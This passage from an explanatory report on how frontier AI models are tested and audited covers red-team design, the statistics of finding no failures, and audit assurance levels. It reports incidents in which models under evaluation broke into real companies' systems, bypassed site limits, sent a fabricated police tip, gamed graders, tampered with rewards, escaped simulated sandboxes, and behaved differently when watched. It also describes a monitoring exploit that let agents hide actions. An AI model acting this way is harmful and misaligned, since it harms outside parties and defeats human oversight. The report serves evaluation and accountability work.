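Better reporting would not make the tests themselves better. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a company could fully meet their reporting standard with a badly flawed evaluation, as long as it disclosed enough for outsiders to spot the flaws.

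### A red-team exercise, step by step

Red-teaming is harder to specify because attackers need the freedom to improvise. Feffer and colleagues drew up questions that organisers should answer before, during and after an exercise. Before it starts, organisers should identify the model version, the safeguards already in place, the kind of attack they are worried about, and what would count as success.

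In the running example, suppose the company announces that professional hackers attacked its model for three weeks. Readers would still need to know whether the hackers used the public version, which has filters, or a version without them. Only an attack on the public version tests the filters, and it tests them together with the model.

Feffer and colleagues also ask whether the team's resources match those of the people it imitates. A criminal group might spend six months on the model and share what it learned with other groups, while the red team had only three weeks. The organisers should explain whom they left out of the team and what its members stood to gain. If the company paid for each flaw, for example, members would have a reason to collect many small ones and avoid a difficult attack that might fail.

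The number of red-teaming findings is hard to interpret. If ten testers get past the filters with the same trick, one company might report ten successful attacks and another might report one flaw. The total also rises with the team's size, skill and time, so a company that reports 40 flaws may have a worse model than one that reports five, or may just have looked harder. The percentage of attacks that succeed is also hard to interpret unless the company explains what it counted as an attempt.

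Two teams working separately can learn more from the count by checking how much their findings overlap. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and four appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's flaws, so its 10 flaws are probably about a third of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The teams found 18 different flaws between them, leaving about 12 that neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. For AI models, the estimate will probably be too low, because both teams are likely to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

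After the exercise, the organisers should report what they found, what they withheld and why, how much time and money they used, who will fix the flaws, and how anyone will check that the fixes work. Reporting on the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined fell well short of this. Only three led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and one of those came with a full set of 38,961 attacks that other developers could reuse. The organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowd workers but not what the expert teams cost. Those exercises date from 2023 or earlier. A year later, Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* still acknowledged many open questions about how to run red-teaming, and "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well it works.

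### Why finding no failure proves little

If a model never fails in 300 trials, that result statistically supports a much weaker claim than that the model is safe.

If a model passes 300 independent trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would have a 99% chance of passing each trial, so its chance of passing all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A higher failure rate would make a perfect record even less likely. The testers can't rule out rates below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a model used a million times would fail about 10,000 times.

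A convenient approximation is that after *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 3 divided by *n*.

| Independent trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

A 1% upper bound on the failure rate may be good enough for a chatbot that sometimes gets a recipe wrong, but not for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. Few testers could run the three million careful trials needed to establish a much lower bound.

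The bound also holds only if the trials are independent, and repeated attempts at one task usually aren't. In the test of the coding agent, 93 of the 128 tasks gave the same result all eight times. If testers reach 300 trials by running 30 tasks ten times each, and the repeats nearly always agree, they learn little more than they would from 30 trials, and the upper bound is close to 10%.

The trials must also resemble real use. Testers who write 300 polite requests in English learn little about how the model responds to angry ones in Thai. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a full system and then to several AI agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation.

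One possible solution is to examine a random sample of real conversations. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two researchers who disagree about this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors can't trust test environments alone and need to sample a model's ordinary behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such sampling doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. His objection is especially serious before release, when there are no public conversations to sample.

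Deliberate attackers make the problem worse because they look for the requests most likely to work and can keep trying. Testers who see no failures in 300 trials can barely rule out that an attack gets past the safeguard 1% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The 3-divided-by-*n* rule also doesn't apply to a red team that finds nothing, because its attacks are not a random sample. A clean result shows that the team, with the access and time it had, found no attack that worked.

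### How results change with the scoring and the setting

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an average score can leave out. The researchers, who work at Google, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 short questions that most people would find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four closely related versions.

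The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a group of related questions as solved only if the model answered all the versions correctly and consistently across repeated tries. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each could solve every group when given several chances, so the models had the ability to answer the questions but did not use it reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

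Part of the drop comes from the stricter rule, because a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of being right four times in a row, even if the questions stay the same. The failure rates also don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. The study is good evidence that a model with a high average score can still be unreliable, but its failure rates are a weak guide to how often a model fails in everyday use.

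A test of dangerous abilities should score the model's best attempt, because a criminal who uses it to write an exploit needs it to succeed only once. A filter that blocks requests for exploits has to work every time, so a test of safeguards should measure how often the filter blocks every one of a series of attempts. Averaging over single attempts understates the danger from the model and overstates the protection from the filter.

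Giving a model more time to reason can also change its score, but more on some tasks than on others. In the study, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Testers who allow more reasoning time may therefore come close to measuring a model's full ability in one area but not in another.

A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. In August 2026 Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but changed the description of the user. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning, when the user appeared to work at an AI company. AI company staff run many of the tests, so the results may make models look slightly more careful than they are with everyone else. Older models sometimes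 wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but Steinhardt says that newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect.

More generally, a model may behave differently when it detects that somebody is testing it.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common type of cyber evaluation, the model has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that block hacking in the public version. This is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers.

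After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environment. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

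The most serious incident happened because the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, so it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It did this in four runs, and in each one it carried on after eventually recognising that the company was real.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used its credentials to get further into the company's network. In the last incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations,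 and neither had noticed the attack.

These incidents also show how easily a small test can miss a rare failure. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 300 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 1.3% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that even the large review missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

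The cases Anthropic disclosed in October were milder but more varied. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to avoid limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Some of the cases happened outside tests, while Anthropic's staff were using the models for their own work.

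Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives more detail. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It sent the police a tip from a supposed witness who remembered seeing someone matching the suspect's description, although the page described no suspect. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic found the submission more than two months later, a delay the police department called "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that all the October cases had minimal real-world effects. That may be right, but the company was assessing harm caused by its own models, and at least one affected agency took the matter more seriously.

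Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also stopped some public evaluations or moved them offline. In the company's tests, its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases. This is a useful check, but the tools' designers already knew about those cases, so it gives little evidence of how the tools would handle a new one.

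Anthropic had already written stricter rules for outside testers after the July incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks them to isolate the test environment, check the isolation before every evaluation, and have a monitor stop any run that goes beyond its limits. Testers should also make sure each task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. The instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than saying there is none, so that it still has a clear rule to follow if somebody leaves a connection open by mistake.

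Isolation makes a test safer but can make it less realistic. A model that will browse the web for its users may behave differently on a copy of a few websites, and a closed test can't show how it would treat a server that belongs to a real stranger. Better simulations can avoid some of this conflict, but Anthropic still thinks people need to discuss more widely how much risk to accept for a more realistic test.

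### What imperfect tests still find

A test can prove that a model is dangerous even when it can't prove that the model is safe. If a model completes a difficult break-in once under fair conditions, it has that ability, even if the other 49 tasks in the test were badly chosen. Small samples and unusual settings mostly weaken claims that something is absent, such as a dangerous ability.

Evaluators who defend their work mostly accept its limits. Stosz told NPR that test results are still among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, warned that results may not hold outside the settings tested, but also said there is now "some pretty strong evidence" that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Because this claim is that something doesn't happen, it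 needs more support than a report that a model cheated. It may still be the best judgement available, and without tests there would be much less evidence for it.

Developers can also find serious faults before release without a representative test, because they can recognize a fault without knowing how often it would appear in public use. In February 2026, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had apparently learned to please whoever graded its work. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version that had not learned the habit, and changed the training tasks.

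A later experiment checked whether tests could detect a model known to be faulty. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn a reward. It then put the model through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, with another AI model simulating the outside world so that no real system was at risk. The faulty model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. In other tests it tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before the extra training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved less badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

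The simulations were unrealistic in many ways, yet they exposed a severe fault. Similar experiments could also help estimate the share of dangerous models that a test would catch, which is one of the largest gaps in the frameworks. But this one used a single model with an obvious fault, and the people who planted the fault knew what to look for. To estimate the share, a developer would need many models with different, subtler faults, and testers who did not know which ones were faulty.

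## What an audit examines and how far its conclusions can be trusted

A test can show how a model behaves under certain conditions, while an audit examines whether customers and regulators can believe what the company says about the model's safety.

Miles Brundage and colleagues give the fullest account of how an audit could work at a frontier AI company, though several of them work for assessors that could expect business from such audits. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit he describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as more of a think tank than an auditor, although it plans some pilot audits.

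### The parts of an audit

Suppose the company with the cyber-capable model claims that its staff ran fifty practice break-ins before releasing the model, and that the model gives criminals little help. An auditor can settle the first claim by checking the test logs. The second is a judgement, so the auditor needs criteria for how much help counts as "little".

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check claims of both kinds, in each of the four risk categories, against the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice. They concede that there is not yet an agreed, detailed set of criteria for frontier AI.

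The auditor then needs access to the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its decision-making process. Hardware matters because training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing power. If a company's records account for only four fifths of what its chips did last year, the rest may have gone into a model the auditor doesn't know about.

With that access, the auditor can repeat some of the company's tests, run private tests of its own, attack the safeguards, read the records of past release decisions and interview the people who made them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, as many scientists do. They also want auditors to be free to widen their inquiry when they find something unexpected. These two aims conflict a little, but an auditor can meet both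 by reporting planned and unplanned findings separately.

The final report should state what the auditor covered, what they left out and why, the level of assurance, and the reasoning behind each conclusion. It should also name the conditions its conclusions depend on, such as the model version and safety settings. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

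### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the company

An abstraction error occurs when everything in an audit report is correct but readers still come away with the wrong idea of the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues describe four such errors.

An audit can mislead if it covers only the most visible or best-behaved system. Frontier developers keep many models at once, including training snapshots, research models, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditing a flagship model with excellent safeguards reveals little about a research model that has none.

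An audit's conclusions may also no longer apply if the product changes afterwards. The company can make the product more dangerous without changing the model, for instance by connecting it to a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. The same problem arises if the auditor tested a trial set-up that never matched the public one.

Safe parts can combine into something unsafe. A model might refuse to plan a break-in but answer three harmless-looking questions in separate conversations, and a criminal could put the answers together. The model may also behave differently when other software lets it take a long series of actions on its own. Auditing the model alone can therefore understate the risk, but it can also overstate it, because strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.

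The last error is to assume that a company with a well-protected product protects its secrets equally well. Customers may face logins, usage limits and monitoring while the servers that hold the model's weights are much easier to break into. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

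### A favourable three-week audit

Suppose a respected firm spends three weeks testing the company's flagship model through its public interface. It reports no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The firm did its work well and every sentence in its report is true. The report still leaves all of these questions open:

- Could the model complete the attacks with its filters switched off, or with more skilful prompting?
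- Is there a stronger unreleased model that the company's engineers already use?
- Do some business customers have a version with fewer safeguards?
- What can the model do when it controls other software, or when many copies work together?
- Is the model that customers use today the one the firm tested?
- Could somebody steal the weights?
- Does the company follow its own release policy, and who can overrule it?
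- Did the company hide anything from the firm?

A customer who wants to use the flagship model for ordinary office work may not need most of the answers, but an insurer covering the whole company does, as does a government worried about a catastrophe.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an auditor has ruled out. They also give cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

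| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its raw reasoning; some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
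| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; staff in several departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; safety-related internal messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; serious misstatements | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
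| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but they assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels are meant to catch a company that lies. Brundage and colleagues think the fourth level might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

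For now, they recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They admit that some other professions would consider a first-level engagement too limited to count as an audit. The hypothetical three-week audit would not reach even the first level, because the firm used only the public interface and couldn't switch off the filters.

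The levels combine features, such as duration, scope and access, that don't always go together in practice. When METR and Redwood Research stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, they had only three weeks and examined one system, which fits the first level. But they could read internal code and talk to technical staff, which the first level only partly allows. An assessor who published a single number for that work would hide either its depth or its narrowness.

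### Access to models, documents and people

Most outside evaluators have only "black-box" access, which means they can send a model prompts and read its answers. With "grey-box" access, they also see some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. "White-box" access includes the model's weights and internal activity, and lets auditors retrain the model to see what abilities this brings out.

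Companies worry that auditors will leak valuable secrets. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises and devices, or by letting only a few team members see the most sensitive material. The company, in turn, should not be able to see the auditor's tests, because it could train its next model to pass them. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried an arrangement with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute that protects both sides. They ran evaluations inside a sealed part of a computer chip, but so far only on small systems that no customer uses.

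Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Staff can explain which documents matter and what was never written down.

Recent arrangements differ considerably in how much access they give evaluators. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing a single chapter of the company's August risk report.

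OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. Depending on the assessment, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and snapshots of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Several researchers complained that the agreements fell short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports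 both views.

An auditor may be unable to publish what it learns from a company's employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing such information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

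### Is the audited model the deployed one?

A company could, by mistake or on purpose, give an auditor a different model from the one its customers use. At the second level, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check for this with a "statistical signature".

To check whether the public product runs the same model as the copy under audit, the auditor sends several thousand prompts to the copy and records how often it gives each answer. The auditor then sends the same prompts to the product through ordinary customer accounts. The frequencies should agree, apart from chance variation, if the same model is behind both, but some will probably differ if the company has swapped or retrained the model.

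A mismatch with the approved model's answers doesn't prove deception, because a new filter or a change in the model's hidden instructions can alter the answers too. The check can also miss a real substitution. If the company sends 10% of its customers to a different version, an auditor who checks 20 randomly chosen accounts has a 12% chance of missing it (0.9 to the power of 20). A company determined to cheat could learn to recognise the auditor's prompts and send them to the approved model.

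Stronger methods would replace comparisons of behaviour with records that are hard to forge. In hardware attestation, a chip produces a signed statement of what it is running. A "proof of training" would tie a finished model to the computation that made it. Compute accounting adds up what a company's chips have done and looks for large training runs that the company didn't disclose. These methods belong to the third and fourth levels. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible, and called for research and trials on both.

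### How long a conclusion lasts

An audit can go out of date even if the auditor examined the right model. Suppose a company updates its product every week, and each update has a 5% chance of changing something that matters to the conclusion. The chance that at least one update has done so is 49% after 13 weeks and 93% after a year.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as that part changes, rather than repeating the whole audit every week. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so an auditor could examine them once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would monitor the public product continuously and raise an alarm if its behaviour moved outside the approved range. If an important condition stopped holding, the certificate would not be valid until someone had checked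 again.

It is hard to decide which changes are important. Financial auditors have working rules for how large an error must be to matter, but there is no agreed equivalent for an AI model that has become slightly better at hacking.

The exercise at OpenAI shows how quickly both good and bad findings can go out of date. METR and Redwood Research assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. Their findings included an exploit that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. By the time they published a summary in October, OpenAI had told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards in use. The two groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

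### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

The best-documented example of a first-level audit concerns *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic wrote partly as practice for possible future duties under its own safety policy. The report assesses whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might, acting on their own, contribute to a later catastrophe. It covers nine ways this could happen, such as slipping hidden flaws into code or poisoning the training data of future models, and concludes that the risk is very low but not quite negligible.

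METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks, from a first draft in August to publication at the end of October. METR's staff read the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability, and that its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble, had not been trained to look harmless.

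That list led to the most useful finding in the review. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic found the problem because an outsider asked it to support a particular statement, not because of any test of the model.

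METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of the arguments were overconfident. In its view, a model might pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it, or might behave well because it recognised a test. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant problems and nine minor ones, mainly because Anthropic had since improved its report.

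The review has clear limits. METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model than the old one, and it couldn't publish the answers to its list of assumptions. The question was also narrow, leaving out dangers such as helping novices make biological weapons.

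METR's agreement also rested partly on Opus 4's modest abilities and on experience with earlier models. Those reasons get weaker as models improve, as the next review shows. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time, though, it was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, one of the four main claims behind that conclusion.

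METR also found the evidence on what the model could do unconvincing. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom said in their final answers that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them, which a reader would have had no reason to suspect from the final count of 0 of 16 alone.

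METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was sensible evidence to use, but an auditor who has to reach a conclusion before release doesn't have it. The review might have been less favourable if METR had finished it before the launch.

METR (2026) published a third review in May, on the section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research.

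### Did the second level arrive by mid-2026?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues forecast that second-level audits would become feasible in "early to mid-2026" if someone invested in standard methods and ways to protect companies' secrets.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was the closest thing to such an audit in that period. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have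 made it very hard to shut down.

This assessment covered companies and was not prompted by a public release, so it avoided the error of looking only at the flagship product. It fell short of the second level in other ways. The assessment window was four weeks, while the second level calls for months. METR's executive summary mentions no attempt to reproduce the companies' own evaluations or to check that the models under review matched the ones in use. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR acknowledges that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements.

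Engagements that look more like the second level began in the autumn. METR's staff have had employee-like access at Anthropic since October, and in November Apollo Research announced that a team of six would work inside OpenAI for four months. No assessor appears to have published an audit labelled second-level. On the public evidence, the forecast was probably several months too early, though the lack of a finished example doesn't refute it, because it concerned what would be possible.

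### Is it worth auditing a whole company?

A sceptic could object that no one can audit everything a company-wide audit is meant to cover. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's arrangement at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents, and called whatever such teams don't reach "sampling error dressed up as assurance" (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

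An auditor who checks only a sample of a company's decisions can miss violations. Suppose a company made 40 important safety decisions last year and broke its own policy in three of them. An auditor who examines ten at random has a 41% chance of seeing none of the three.

Auditors can use AI for some of the reading, but the AI can introduce errors. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at the company investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

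Cost is a weaker objection. Even for the smallest developer that the Illinois audit law could cover, a $1 million audit would take only 0.2% of annual revenue. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a company that released six models a year would spend a total of $1.8 million to $3.6 million to give each one a first-level audit. Much of that money would pay for examining the same policies and managers six times. A company-wide audit could examine them once, but it would still have to test the models, and it could cost more than $1 million, which is the lower end of the estimate. The time that audits take from the company's own senior engineers may be a larger burden than the fees, but nobody seems to have estimated it.

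The complaint about vagueness has more force. "Safety culture" has no agreed measure, and a conclusion that a company "manages risk responsibly" would be almost impossible to prove wrong. Auditors can avoid this by testing precise claims. Apollo's work at OpenAI addresses four:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
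- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence could show any of these to be false, and readers will be able to see which ones Apollo managed to check.

However, splitting a company into precise claims brings back some of the original problem. All four claims could be true of a company that stores its weights carelessly, because none of them concerns theft. Somebody still has to decide whether the list of claims is complete and what the answers together show about the company. Brundage and colleagues assign that job to a lead auditor, who would combine the work of different specialists. They hope for a standard method, perhaps modelled on the structured safety arguments that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants, but no such method exists yet for a whole AI company.

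## Who checks the auditors

Few people who read an audit report can check it. An insurer that reads a favourable report on the cyber-capable model never sees the test logs or meets the engineers, so it has to trust the auditor instead of the company. It has good reason to trust the auditor if the auditor is independent, is competent, works to an agreed standard and can publish unfavourable findings, and if someone else inspects the auditor's work. In frontier AI, private contracts and voluntary promises partly meet the first four conditions, but no one yet has the job of inspecting the auditors.

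### When the company pays

AI companies usually choose their own auditors, and some pay them. According to Jefferson Public Radio, evaluators have told California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Financial auditing has the same problem. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial auditing finds a systematic bias towards conclusions that suit management, but they don't say how large it is. One scandal can't show the size of that bias, but it does suggest that an auditor's other business with a client deserves at least as much attention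 as the audit fee.

Letting a company choose its auditor can bias the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors each have a 20% chance of mistakenly approving a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If an outside body picks one at random, the chance of a mistaken approval is 20%. If the company can try all five and publish only a favourable report, the chance that at least one approves is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

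The AI arrangement that looks most like Andersen's is Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. But Accenture already works with a different part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

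On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, their minimum conditions rule out evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern, that have other significant commercial business with those companies, or that accept rewards contingent on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. That doesn't show that Faculty will soften its findings, and a large consulting group may depend less on any one client than a small nonprofit does. But outsiders have no easy way to tell whether Faculty is softening its findings.

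Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some may come from AI companies and still hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they assess.

### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, $10 million would pay for 16 to 33 audits at the first assurance level. Assessors would rotate after a set period, as the auditors of listed companies in the UK must.

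An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. But Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding, so the companies could still influence who qualifies as an assessor. They could also stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but it would require a law.

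Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists also favours pooled funding, with both governments and companies contributing. Anthropic agrees that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but wrote in September that no settled system existed.

California's November recommendations raise the possibility that a regulator could instead assign auditors to companies. This would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, regardless of who paid for the audit. But the regulator would need to know which auditors were good, and would itself have to avoid becoming too close to the industry.

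METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no funding from AI companies or their executives. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is a large sum for a research nonprofit, but only about 7% of what Anthropic expects to invest alongside Accenture.

Refusing fees doesn't make METR fully independent. It has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because they give it access to unreleased models and to computing power it doesn't fully pay for. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one of its assessments had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

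A pooled fund wouldn't remove these ties either, because a company could still withdraw an evaluator's permission to see its models, whoever pays the evaluator's salary. Only a legal right of access would change that, which is one advantage of the Illinois audit law over voluntary schemes.

### Who is able to do the work

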